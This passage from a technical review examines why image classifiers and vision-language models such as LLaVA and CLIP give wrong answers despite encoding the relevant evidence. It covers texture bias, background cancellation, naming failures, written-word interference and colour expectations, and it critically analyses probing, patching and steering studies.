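The evidence on shape and texture is less clear. The ResNet-50 in Hermann and colleagues' probing experiment named the texture on 44.9% of the images. If its remaining answers had been spread evenly over the other 15 categories, it would have named the shape about 3.7% of the time, but it did so 15.7% of the time. Shape therefore probably influenced its answers somewhat, unless the style transfer left traces of the original texture. However, the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested did far worse than people on black silhouettes, where no texture competes with the shape.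 If texture merely outweighed shape, removing it should have helped more. Silhouettes also look very different from the photographs these networks were trained on, which could also explain their poor performance.

Retraining only the last layer can help show whether a network's texture bias comes from that layer or from earlier ones. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50, using Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the texture of a random painting. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the same images gave a shape bias of 81.4%. The original last layer was therefore giving shape less weight than it could have, but retraining it closed only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the texture bias seems to arise before the last layer, which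 is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that shape information is lost at the pooling step.

### Partial cancellation in a pet classifier

Cancellation is harder to demonstrate, because a researcher has to measure the separate contributions and not only their total. Shu did this for backgrounds in a ResNet-18 trained to classify pets. The head receives 512 activations, one per channel, and gives each a positive or negative weight for the network's original top answer. Shu made small changes to the background of each photograph. He added up their effect on the score through the channels with positive weights (U₊) and, separately, through those with negative weights (U₋). He then computed

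R = (U₊ + U₋)² / (U₊² + U₋²)

R is 0 if the two effects cancel completely and 2 if they are equal in size and direction. For example, effects of 3 and −1 give an R of 4/10, or 0.4. A value of 1 means the effects neither cancel nor reinforce each other overall.

Across 444 photographs, R averaged 0.906 for changes to the background (95% confidence interval 0.868 to 0.944) and 1.089 for changes to the animal (1.054 to 1.125). An earlier set of 128 photographs gave similar values, 0.858 and 1.122. The channels therefore carried background information to the head with partly opposing effects, which on average reduced the background's influence.

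The cancellation was slight, and it was absent in 178 of the 444 photographs. It also depended on how Shu grouped the channels. When Shu entered all 512 channels separately into the same formula, the average for background changes was 9.26, so most of the channels' effects reinforced one another. The opposition appeared only between the totals for positive and negative weights. Random divisions into two groups of the same sizes gave values about 0.79 higher than the division by sign.

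Shu reports several results that count against a general theory of cancellation:

- In a vision transformer, the effects of a background change along different processing routes cancelled strongly, with an R of 0.284. Random changes to the same activations gave 0.277, so the cancellation was not specific to backgrounds.
- In Swin-T, another transformer, the effects of a background change reinforced each other (1.113).
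- Heavy blur lowered R in the pet classifier from 0.906 to 0.619. Yet Shu's measure of the background's net effect rose by about 60%, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. Stronger cancellation did not make the classifier less sensitive to the background.
- Shu predicted that weakening certain units in the vision transformer would increase the effect of a background change. This first failed to produce a clear result, with units grouped by their position in the layer. It succeeded after he regrouped them by their measured effects, and again on images he had set aside.

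Shu's single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it builds in part on his own earlier papers. It also concerns the cancellation of backgrounds, which is useful to a classifier. Shu's pet experiment did not test whether a texture-biased classifier cancels information about an object's shape. Testing that would require the same sums for a change of shape with the texture held constant.

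### Older networks and current models

All these experiments, including Shu's in 2026, tested classifiers designed between 2012 and 2021. Their scores do not show how much models released in 2025 and 2026 rely on texture or background. Changes to training were enough to make one network design prefer shape to texture, so the scores are a poor guide to models trained on much larger and more varied collections of images.

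Texture or background can outweigh evidence about the object in any readout that combines several sources of evidence, so this effect is more likely to carry over to other models than any particular score. In models that also process text, the stronger cue can be a word written in the picture.

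## Vision-language models that cannot name what their encoders distinguish

An image classifier can only choose from its list of labels, but a VLM can in principle produce any name its language model has learned. In practice, VLMs often fail to name objects that their own encoders distinguish well, even in ordinary photographs with no misleading texture or background. Researchers disagree about where in the model the failure arises and how much of it is due to the tests.

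### LLaVA and its encoder

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM from 2023, takes its vision encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with texts. CLIP turns an image and a list of labels into vectors and picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. It picks the right label from ImageNet's 1,000 for 74.8% of photographs. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, showed LLaVA the same photographs and asked what type of object was in each. Its answer contained the right label for only 22.8% of them. They also tested nine other VLMs, including GPT-4, and all did worse than CLIP on ImageNet.

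They repeated the test on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, 196 car models and the 101 mostly broad categories in the Caltech101 dataset. They also trained linear probes on the last layer of LLaVA's language model.

| Method | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's free answer contains the label | 22.8% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| Label that LLaVA's probabilities favour, after adjustment | 47.6% | 26.8% | 48.8% | 85.6% |
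| Probe on LLaVA's last layer, last token | 76.9% | 94.5% | 81.0% | 96.7% |
| Probe on LLaVA's last layer, average of all tokens | 77.1% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 97.3% |
| Probe on the CLIP encoder | 85.2% | 98.6% | 91.5% | 97.6% |

For the second row, Zhang and colleagues did not let LLaVA write freely. They computed the probability it gave to each label in the list and took the highest, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 22.8% to 35.3%. Then they corrected for labels that LLaVA tends to favour whatever the picture shows:

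score = t · P(label | image, question) + (1 − t) · P(label | question)

When t is above 1, the second term is negative and penalises labels that are likely without the image. Suppose LLaVA gives "Chihuahua" a probability of 0.30 with a photograph and 0.20 without it, and gives "Pekinese" 0.25 and 0.02. With t = 1.5, "Chihuahua" scores 0.35 and "Pekinese" scores 0.365, so "Pekinese" now ranks higher. This correction raised accuracy from 35.3% to 47.6%, so the wording of the question and how common a label is had been outweighing some of the evidence from the image.

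The probes still did far better. Zhang and colleagues report no control task for them, but a probe that had only memorised its training photographs could not have reached 96% accuracy on new ones. To check for errors in the set-up, they also trained a probe on the first position in LLaVA's input, which comes before the image and cannot hold information about it. That probe identified 0.7% of the flowers, about what guessing would give. A more serious doubt is whether the 96% probe recognised the kinds of flower or just their colours.

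### Dog breeds and bird species

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) followed categories through LLaVA in more detail. They trained separate probes on the encoder, on the projection that converts its activations for the language model, and on the language model's output. Their photographs showed 15 dog breeds, including the Pekinese and the Shih-Tzu, and 15 bird species. For comparison, they also used 15 broad categories such as "bus" and "dog". Each question listed all 15 names in the set, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

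| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Dog breeds | Bird species | Broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder | 91.9% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Probe on the projection | 88.7% | 87.3% | 95.8% |
| Probe on the language model's output | 25.9% | 34.1% | 91.1% |
| Text answer | 19.9% | 34.6% | 90.2% |

Accuracy averaged over dogs and birds fell from 92.1% at the encoder to 88.0% at the projection, then to 30.0% at the language model's output and 27.3% in the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the probes on the encoder and the projection correctly identified a photograph of a Pekinese, but the answer was "Shih-Tzu".

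The projection therefore preserves most of the distinctions the encoder makes, at least in a form that a linear probe can decode. Coat colour may explain part of the probes' success with dogs, since the 15 breeds include the bluetick and the black-and-tan coonhound.

The control task doesn't help answer that question. Chandhok and colleagues shuffled the breed labels among the photographs and trained new probes on another VLM, LLaVA-NEXT. Accuracy fell to between 4.7% and 6.1% at all three stages, which they took as support for the probes. But each photograph had its own random label, so any probe would have failed on new photographs, however much it could memorise.

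LLaVA-NEXT named 31.0% of the dogs correctly with a 7-billion-parameter language model, 36.9% with a 13-billion-parameter one and 49.4% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The accuracy of probes on the projection stayed near 87% for all three, so the improvement must have come mostly from how the language model used its input.

### Is the category still there at the last layer?

Both groups probed the output of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model. Zhang and colleagues could still identify 96% of flowers among 102 kinds, but Chandhok and colleagues could identify only 26% of dogs among 15 breeds.

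The choice of categories could explain some of this. Since 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, a probe that failed on every dog could still reach 88.2% overall. The 77.1% on ImageNet therefore doesn't show that information about dog breeds remains in the last layer. But information about flowers and car models, which are also fine-grained categories, does remain there. It would be odd for LLaVA's language model to preserve the differences among 196 car models but not those among dog breeds.

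The amount of training data doesn't explain it either. The flower probe learned from about 20 photographs per category, and the dog probe from about 100.

A more likely explanation is that the probes used activations from different tokens. Zhang and colleagues used the activations for the image and the question, before LLaVA had produced any of its answer. Chandhok and colleagues say they trained their probe on the average of the "output response tokens". If these are the tokens of the answer, the probe used activations from after the model had selected a name, such as "Shih-Tzu", and would mostly recover that name.

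The results for broad categories fit this explanation. The probe on LLaVA-NEXT's output and the model's text answers had almost the same accuracy at every size (94.1% and 94.1%, 95.7% and 95.8%, 97.0% and 97.0%), as one would expect if the probe reads off the answer. But in InstructBLIP, another VLM, the output probe identified 60.7% of the birds and the text answers only 13.0%, so its output activations held much more information than its text answers showed.

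Even within one study, results can depend heavily on which position is probed. On flowers, probes on single positions within the image part of LLaVA's last layer scored between 17% and 26%, while a probe on the final position scored 94.5%. Running both kinds of probe on the same dog photographs would probably settle the disagreement. Until someone does, the 30.0% is weak evidence that the language model discards information about the breed. In both studies, the breed or species information reaches the language model but usually doesn't appear in the answer.

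### Faulty labels and answer formats

Some of the gap comes from how researchers score the answers. The clearest case is the 0.0% for cars, where an answer counts as correct only if it contains the dataset's exact name for the car. GPT-4 scored 0.1% on the same test and 58.2% once the question listed the names. On ImageNet, accepting synonyms raised LLaVA's accuracy only from 22.8% to 24.6%. However, correct but generic answers still counted as wrong, and Angheben and colleagues found such answers to be common in a newer model.

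*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* makes the strongest case against the reported weakness. Its annotators relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes, listing every object in each that belonged to an ImageNet class. They found several valid labels for 37.9% of the photographs and none for 4.3%. For another 9.6%, they found valid labels, but the original label was not among them.

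With the new labels, the accuracy of five VLMs rose by 6.0 to 10.8 percentage points. The accuracy of classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels hardly changed, and the best went from 90.1% to 90.0%. The study concludes that much of the reported weakness of VLMs is due to bad labels and bad test design.

For three of the VLMs, the study also tested the underlying encoder in its original form, as a model that matches images with labels. Each of these VLMs can therefore be compared with its encoder, as LLaVA was with CLIP.

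| VLM | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Points behind its encoder, original labels | Points behind its encoder, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | 45 | 39 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% | 20 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | 15 | 10 |

Correcting the labels closed between a seventh and a third of the gap. This may overstate the effect of the corrections, because the scoring counted every answer as correct for the 4.3% of photographs without a valid label, which adds more points for a model that had been getting those photographs wrong. The comparison is also approximate, because the encoders may have changed somewhat when developers trained the VLMs.

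The answer format mattered more than the labels for some models. When LLaVA-OneVision had to choose from all 1,000 names, 26.8% of its answers were not on the list. Counting these as errors gave 52.8% accuracy on the new labels. Replacing each with the most similar name on the list gave 62.8%, and letting the model answer freely before matching its answer to the list gave 70.6%. Other formats overstate VLMs' accuracy. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the three alternatives were random, 90.7% when they were easily confused with it, and 74.7% when it had to choose from the full list.

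The relabelling left out most wild animals, which are hard for non-experts to identify, but included the dog breeds. To check a difficult case, the study used 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. With the better labels, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.9% and its encoder's from 66.7% to 88.7%, which widened the gap between them. The VLM correctly labelled 3.6% of the polecats and the encoder 67.9%.

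These figures are rough because they come from so few photographs, and Qwen3-VL got no credit for answers outside the list. It did much better, at 83.7%, when it had only four names to choose from. Still, the original labels had understated the encoder's ability as well as the VLM's, so faulty labels can't be the main explanation for the gap on fine-grained categories. Developers have released stronger models since these five, which date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap may well have narrowed further.

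### Names that were rare in training

A VLM may also fail to name a category because its training rarely or never paired the name with pictures of it. Its encoder could group photographs of Pekinese together, and its language model could have learned from text what a Pekinese is, without anything connecting the name to the photographs.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet label occurred in the text that accompanied LLaVA's training images. LLaVA was right 82.7% of the time for labels that occurred more than 10,000 times and 3.0% of the time for labels that occurred fewer than ten times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76 for LLaVA but −0.13 for CLIP, so the frequent categories were not simply easier to recognise. Dog breeds were among the rare categories, and Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the examples in one of LLaVA's main training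 sets were about them.

A weakness of the correlation is that frequent labels tend to be everyday words, which a model is likely to use anyway when asked what is in a picture. LLaVA might therefore do badly on rare labels because it tends to output common words, even if it has learned the rare ones.

Offering the model just two names removes most of this problem. Given two flower names, LLaVA chose the right one 67.1% of the time and CLIP 96.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. LLaVA's trouble with flowers is therefore evidently more than a preference for saying "flower". However, a model can still fail to give either name. BLIP-2, another VLM, scored 14.3% on ImageNet objects with two options, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its answers must have contained neither name.

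Further training gives stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on labelled images from each of the four datasets, and its accuracy on new images rose to 85.7% on ImageNet, 97.6% on flowers, 90.4% on cars and 97.5% on Caltech101. On ImageNet, accuracy no longer correlated with label frequency. Training on captions that included the category name, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass", worked almost as well as training on direct questions and answers, reaching 92.0% on flowers and 85.4% on cars.

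This training could have taught LLaVA both to match names to pictures and to give specific names. A researcher could separate these effects by training the model on half of the breeds and testing it on the other half. If LLaVA only needed to learn to be specific, it should also improve on the breeds it wasn't trained on.

The best available evidence that the link from image to name was missing comes from questions that don't ask for a name, where being more specific did not improve the score. Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about ImageNet objects. One, for example, shows a guinea pig and asks where the animal comes from. LLaVA answered 38.0% correctly from the picture and 55.9% when the question named the object. After training on ImageNet labels together with its original training data, it answered 49.8% correctly from the picture. Learning the names had closed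 about two thirds of the gap.

### A misaligned readout

LLaVA's language model is the readout for its encoder, and it may receive the breed in a format it cannot use. The extra training supports this, because Zhang and colleagues changed only the projection, a small two-layer network. The unchanged encoder already distinguished the categories and the unchanged language model could already produce their names, so LLaVA had lacked a suitable conversion from one to the other.

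The mismatch also shows up at the very end of the model. LLaVA's unembedding matrix computes the scores for the first word of its answer from the last token's activations. This step is essentially linear, like a probe, and a probe on the same activations identified 76.9% of ImageNet objects. The probe differs from the unembedding matrix mainly in having learned its weights from 1.28 million labelled photographs. (The comparison isn't exact, because many names take several tokens and LLaVA computes new activations for each.)

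Zhang and colleagues suggest that the visual activations don't line up with the output vocabulary because the model saw too few examples to align them. On this view, a misaligned readout and a missing link describe the same fault at two levels, since the lack of training examples causes the misalignment in the weights. A model that misnamed even breeds it had often seen named in training would have a misaligned readout without a lack of examples. LLaVA's low accuracy on rare labels and high accuracy on common ones suggest that this is not its main problem.

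It can't fully explain the result either, because the larger versions of LLaVA-NEXT named more breeds. A larger language model may recover more information from a poor conversion, perhaps by working out the breed from features such as a flat face and long hair.

### Naming an object without recalling facts about it

A VLM can also name an object correctly but fail to use that category when answering another question about it. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, asked seven VLMs questions about foods, landmarks, everyday objects and handwritten digits. Each question had two versions. One named the subject in the text and included an uninformative image, such as random pixels. The other showed a picture of the subject and referred to it only with a phrase such as "the landmark in the image".

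For each model, the researchers kept only questions where it could identify the pictured thing and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that the model could answer by guessing. On the remaining questions, the models were right 84.7% of the time when the question named the thing and 42.1% when it only showed a picture. For example, one version of LLaVA correctly gave the year Stonehenge received legal protection when the question named Stonehenge, but gave the wrong year when the question only showed it.

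The gap was largest for digits. When asked for "the digit in the image + 17", the models scored an average of 31.3% across digits, compared with 98.7% when the digit was in the text. They could identify a handwritten 5 and could add 5 and 17, so ignorance of the facts can't explain the gap.

Ashok and colleagues used the logit lens to examine where in LLaVA's language model answers formed. When the model answered correctly from a picture, the probability of its answer began to rise at an earlier layer than when it failed. Correct answers gained most of their probability in layers 15 to 25, which earlier research had linked to recalling facts. The model may sometimes fail because it identifies what the picture shows too late for those layers to retrieve facts about it. Copying the activations for the written name into an earlier layer could test this, but the experiment only observed activations.

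A linear probe on layer 20 was 92.6% to 99.3% accurate at predicting which answers would be wrong on the four kinds of question, but only 64.3% accurate on a broader set of questions about images. The probe may therefore have learned partly which objects or questions were difficult, and not only whether the model had connected the picture with its knowledge.

### Why a naming failure does not show that the category is unused

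A dog's breed may have some influence on every answer LLaVA gives, even though LLaVA chooses the right breed only 20% of the time and a probe identifies it 92% of the time. Chandhok and colleagues also gave the questions, without any images, to Vicuna, the language model that LLaVA is built on. Vicuna chose the right breed 11.6% of the time and the right bird 7.7% of the time, compared with LLaVA's 19.9% and 34.6%. Something in the pictures was therefore affecting LLaVA's choices, particularly for birds.

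LLaVA's probabilities reveal more than its answers. After correction for favoured labels, they could be used to identify the correct one of 1,000 ImageNet labels 47.6% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if they had contained no information about the category. For many photographs, then, this information seems to reach the output but to be outweighed by a general preference for certain words. Even a wrong answer may depend on it. A model that calls a Pekinese a Shih-Tzu, and never a bloodhound, is probably using some of the features that distinguish breeds.

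None of this proves that LLaVA uses the breed itself, because size or coat colour could produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues changed the model's weights, which shows what it could learn to use, but neither they nor Chandhok and colleagues changed the breed information in the original model's activations. Because LLaVA's weights are public, a researcher could take the activations for a Pekinese at the projection, replace the part that lies in the breed directions with the same part from a pug, and record the probabilities of all the breed names. If "pug" rises and "Pekinese" falls while the answer stays "Shih-Tzu", the model uses the breed but gives more weight to something else. If no breed's probability changes, but the same kind of replacement does change the answer for a breed that LLaVA names reliably, that would be good evidence that the model encodes the Pekinese without using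 it.

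## Vision-language models that answer against what they encode

A model can also give a wrong answer because the object in the picture competes with another cue, such as a word written in the image or an expectation learned from text that bananas are yellow. Researchers can often remove or weaken this cue, which helps show whether it outweighed the evidence from the object or the model did not use that evidence at all.

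### Written words and pictured objects

In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, recounts that this worked with other objects and labels too. Goh and colleagues also found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. The label may therefore activate some of the same units as a picture of an iPod, giving CLIP evidence for both "apple" and "iPod".

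Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested whether visual and written evidence can be separated in CLIP. They wrote unrelated words or strings of random letters on ImageNet photographs, and CLIP's accuracy at naming the object fell from 56.7% to 33.0%. They then trained a linear projection of CLIP's output vectors to make the vector for a photograph with a word on it resemble the vector for the same photograph without the word. The projection raised accuracy on the photographs with added text to 40.6%.

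The extra correct answers must come from information already in CLIP's output vectors, as with the retrained classification head for Waterbirds. But the projection recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on photographs without words from 56.7% to 50.4%, so it evidently removed some information about objects along with the words.

A second projection, trained to keep the spelling and discard the rest, suggests that CLIP's encodings of written words and of objects overlap only partly. Using the 64 dimensions it kept, CLIP could still match pictures of words to the right text about 90% of the time. It classified ImageNet objects correctly 0.2% of the time, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. But when Materzyńska and colleagues used CLIP's full vectors to match photographs of objects to pictures of their written names, 10.6% of the matches were right,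 so CLIP encodes some of the same information for an object and its written name.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where in the network a written word starts to override the pictured object. They wrote a wrong label at a random place on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, then trained linear probes on the CLS token at every layer of several CLIP models to identify either the object or the word. The object probes' accuracy rose gradually through the layers. The word probes did poorly in the first half of the network, then improved sharply to over 99% accuracy at the last layer.

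They traced the jump to a small number of attention heads that focus on text. They measured how much of each head's attention to the image went to the area with writing. Starting with the highest-scoring heads, they deleted what each one added to the CLS token, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped by one percentage point. Deleting at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on the photographs with wrong labels by up to 22 points.

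Deleting heads cannot add information about the object to the network, so CLIP must have already encoded the object in the photographs it now classified correctly, and its readout must have been able to use that information. Before the deletion, the word had affected the output more than the object did. The photographs that CLIP still got wrong are harder to interpret, partly because a randomly placed word may cover the object. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) avoids this problem in one of its tests by placing large text so that it never hides the whole object.

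Written words in images also mislead models that answer in text. *Not What You Asked For* cites a benchmark of 99 models that link images and text, whose accuracy fell by an average of 26% when the images contained misleading words. *QuISE* (2026) tested what makes the words effective, using 600 image-question pairs and two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision. Some changes affected only the word's appearance, such as blurring or rotating it, while others affected its meaning, such as replacing "pen" with "object". Meaning was the main factor, which suggests that the word acts as evidence for a rival category rather than merely cluttering the picture. This test measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show how well the language model still encodes the object.

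### The blue banana

An expectation can influence a VLM's answer about a picture even when the picture contains no misleading cue. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, to ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters and asked what colour each object was. They argue that when a VLM answers "yellow" for the banana, it has encoded the blue, but the expectation of yellow determines the answer at a later stage.

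The logit lens gives scores for "blue" and "yellow" at every layer of the language model. The score for "blue" typically overtook the score for "yellow" between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. At the last layer, the seven smaller models gave the higher score to the colour in the picture for 58% to 96% of the images, and the three larger ones did so for 87% to 96%. Errors were therefore uncommon in most models. The error rate depends on the measure, however. InternVL2 gave the higher score to the expected colour for 42% of the images at the last layer, but its accuracy was 83.6% in a later experiment with part of the same dataset.

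The evidence that the models had encoded the colour comes mainly from linear probes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report the probes' accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A tenth of the way through the language model, the AUC was already between 0.865 and 1.000 in the seven smaller models. The probes' confidence was also about the same whether the model then named the right colour or the expected one, with differences below 0.03.

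These probes may have learned to detect that a picture had been edited rather than to decode blue itself, because the reported confidence is for the altered colour as opposed to the normal one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific colours would be a more targeted test. In LLaVA-NeXT, the average confidence was about 0.52 for both correct and incorrect answers, so the lack of a difference means little.

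The split between training and test images also matters, because a probe might do well by recognising a banana from training if the two versions of a picture are in different sets. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies false alarms about hazards on construction sites, prevents this by keeping both pictures of a pair in the same set.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that the final gap between the two scores predicted how often each model was right (a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models), while a measure of how strongly the model encoded the difference did not (0.198). The first correlation is nearly automatic, because they counted a model as right whenever it scored the pictured colour higher, and models with a larger gap in that colour's favour will tend to do so more often.

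### Patching and steering the colour

For the patching experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of the models on the blue banana and on a yellow one. They copied the activations at a middle layer from the yellow banana's run into the blue banana's run, then measured how often the answer changed from the pictured colour to the expected one.

| Activations copied | Answers that changed from the pictured to the expected colour |
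|---|---|
| All positions | 60% to 84% |
| Image positions only | 51% to 84% |
| Text positions only | 0% to 2% |
| Last position only | 0% to 1% |

This shows that the answer depends on information at the image positions. Since the two pictures differ mainly in colour, that information probably includes the colour. But the result comes from images whose colour the model had originally named correctly. If the model already calls the blue banana yellow, copying in the activations of a yellow banana won't change the answer, whether or not the model uses the colour.

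Across all 900 runs, no answer changed from the expected colour to the pictured one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this to confirm that the effect runs in one direction, but the copied activations came from a yellow banana, so they were very unlikely to shift answers the other way. A more informative test, like the one proposed for LLaVA with a pug, would be to copy in activations from a green banana and see whether the score for "green" rises and the score for "blue" falls.

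Steering gives better evidence about the errors. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered the models at every position with d, the difference between the average activations for the altered pictures and for the originals. They also used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen 50 features associated with the altered pictures and weaken 50 associated with the originals. They tested both methods on 293 pictures with unusual colours.

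| Model | Accuracy before steering | Gain from adding d | Gain from steering features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.0% | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| InternVL2 | 83.6% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.4% | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |

Because d is an average over objects of many colours, it can't supply the information that this particular banana is blue. When steering makes the model answer "blue", that information probably came from the model's own activations. For these pictures, then, the evidence suggests that the model used the colour information but the expectation of yellow outweighed it, rather than that the model didn't use it.

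But there were few such pictures. The largest gain, 3.8 points, came from 14 corrected answers and three new errors. The table gives the result for the best of five layers in each model, which tends to overstate the effect. Most errors remained after steering, which may be because the models don't use what they encode or because the steering was too weak.

Colour is an attribute, not a high-level category, so these results don't directly show that VLMs encode categories that their answers don't use. If anything, the wrong answer uses the category, because the model would be biased towards yellow only if it had classified the object as a banana. It may have recognised the banana in the picture and given that too much weight, or it may have got the category from the question, "What color is the banana?"

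A researcher could test categories in the same way by showing a VLM a picture that contains something other than the expected category, such as a Pekinese pulling a sled, and asking for the breed of the sled dog. If the model answered "husky", the same probes and interventions could determine whether it had encoded the Pekinese and whether the breed had affected its scores.

### Measuring the pull of the picture

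A model's output scores can help show whether it fails to use encoded information or uses it but gives more weight to other evidence, without changing the model's activations. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) studies conflicts between an image and a passage of text. It compares the log probabilities of the same two answers when the model receives only the question, the question with the text, the question with the image, and all three. Changes in the difference between the two log probabilities show how far each source moves the model toward one answer, even if the final answer stays the same.

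The method is easy to adapt to the banana example. Suppose "yellow" leads "blue" by 6 points when the picture shows a yellow banana and by 1 point when it shows the same banana in blue. The model answers "yellow" both times, but the change in colour cut the lead by 5 points, so the colour affected the scores without changing the answer. If "yellow" led by 6 points for both pictures, the output would not have used the difference in colour.

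*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) varies the strength of the expectation instead. Even when five VLMs had correctly answered a series of questions about the visual evidence, their final answers were less accurate if the wording created a very strong expectation. The researchers then reworded 100 items per model to weaken the expectation while keeping the same visual cues, and found that this could change the final answer. They chose the rewordings partly for their weaker expectation, so the experiment shows that expectation can outweigh visual evidence but gives little idea of how often it does.

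*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) roughly estimates how often models encode the correct number of things in a picture when they wrongly give the familiar number. The researchers trained nonlinear probes at every layer of the language model in two versions of Qwen. When Qwen made this error, a probe at one or more intermediate layers gave the correct number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter version and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Later layers then favoured the familiar number. Checking many layers makes it more likely that at least one will pass the 50% threshold, although the researchers counted only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new examples.

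### The share of errors with encoded evidence

Veikherman and colleagues estimated the share of VLM errors that occur despite encoded evidence:

μ = P(evidence encoded | the answer is wrong)

Each question asked for an object's colour, material or shape and listed the possible answers. For each question the model got wrong, a probe tested whether the model had encoded where the object was and which attribute it had.

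To build the attribute probe, Veikherman and colleagues used the logit lens to turn the activations for each image patch into a ranking of the whole vocabulary at each layer of the language model. They scored each patch by the proportion of rival words that ranked below the right one. For a red traffic light, a patch scores 0.9 if "red" ranks above nine of the ten other colours. They averaged the scores of all patches inside a box around the object to get one number per layer, then trained a logistic regression on these numbers to predict whether the object had that attribute. In both VLMs, the image comes before the question and its activations can't depend on later text, so the probe could not have picked up the answer from the question.

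A second probe, for the object's position, used attention instead of ranks because attention worked better. The combined probe had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Even a good probe makes mistakes, so the proportion of errors in which it detects evidence is not exactly μ. Let D be that proportion. If the probe detects evidence in a proportion s of the errors where the model encoded it, and in a proportion f of those where it did not, then

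D = μs + (1 − μ)f

Nobody can measure s and f directly, because nobody knows for certain which errors belong in which group. Veikherman and colleagues estimated limits for them by editing the photographs and running the probe again. They blurred everything around the object to make it stand out, which gave a detection rate D₊, and added noise to the object to make it harder to see, which gave a rate D₋. They assume that s is at least D₊ and that f is at most D₋.

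The upper bound follows because (1 − μ)f can't be negative. D is therefore at least μs, which is at least μD₊, so

μ ≤ D / D₊

The lower bound comes from the errors in which the probe detects nothing. Their proportion is 1 − D = μ(1 − s) + (1 − μ)(1 − f). The first term can't be negative, and 1 − f is at least 1 − D₋, so 1 − D is at least (1 − μ)(1 − D₋). Rearranging gives

μ ≥ 1 − (1 − D) / (1 − D₋)

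Suppose the probe detects evidence in 80% of the errors, in 95% after the researcher highlights the object, and in 20% after the researcher degrades it. The upper bound is 0.80/0.95, or 84%, and the lower bound is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%. If the assumptions hold, the model encoded the evidence in 75% to 84% of its errors.

| Model | Errors in which the probe detected evidence | Lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
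| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

The upper bounds are less informative. In the experiment on edited photographs, blurring the surroundings raised LLaVA's detection rate only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which gives an upper bound of about 97%.

### What the bounds assume

The claim that most errors involve encoded evidence depends on the lower bound, which assumes that f is at most D₋. This means that when the model hasn't encoded the evidence, the probe must not falsely detect it more often than it detects evidence in the noisy photographs.

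The noise was moderate, which gives this assumption some support. A person can still recognise the objects, so the probe will often have detected real evidence of them in the noisy photographs, which makes D₋ higher than a pure false alarm rate. LLaVA's lower bound implies a D₋ of about 31%.

But the noise can also remove whatever causes the false alarms. Suppose a green chair stands on a lawn and the model hasn't encoded the chair's colour. The box around the chair contains some grass, so the probe may still detect "green". The noise covers the grass too, so the false alarm disappears. D₋ would then be lower than f, and the lower bound would be too high. In the example with a bound of 75%, if the probe detected evidence in 95% of the errors where the model had encoded it and in 50% of the other errors, the true share would be only 67%.

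The assumption behind the upper bound could fail too, if the probe missed faint evidence in the original photographs that it would detect in the highlighted ones. The model would then have encoded the evidence even more often than the bound allows, so this failure would threaten the conclusion less.

Some of the errors may also come from the labels. Veikherman and colleagues merged similar attributes to shorten the list of answers, so "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" both became "triangular". A VLM that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore marked wrong. The bounds don't correct for such errors.

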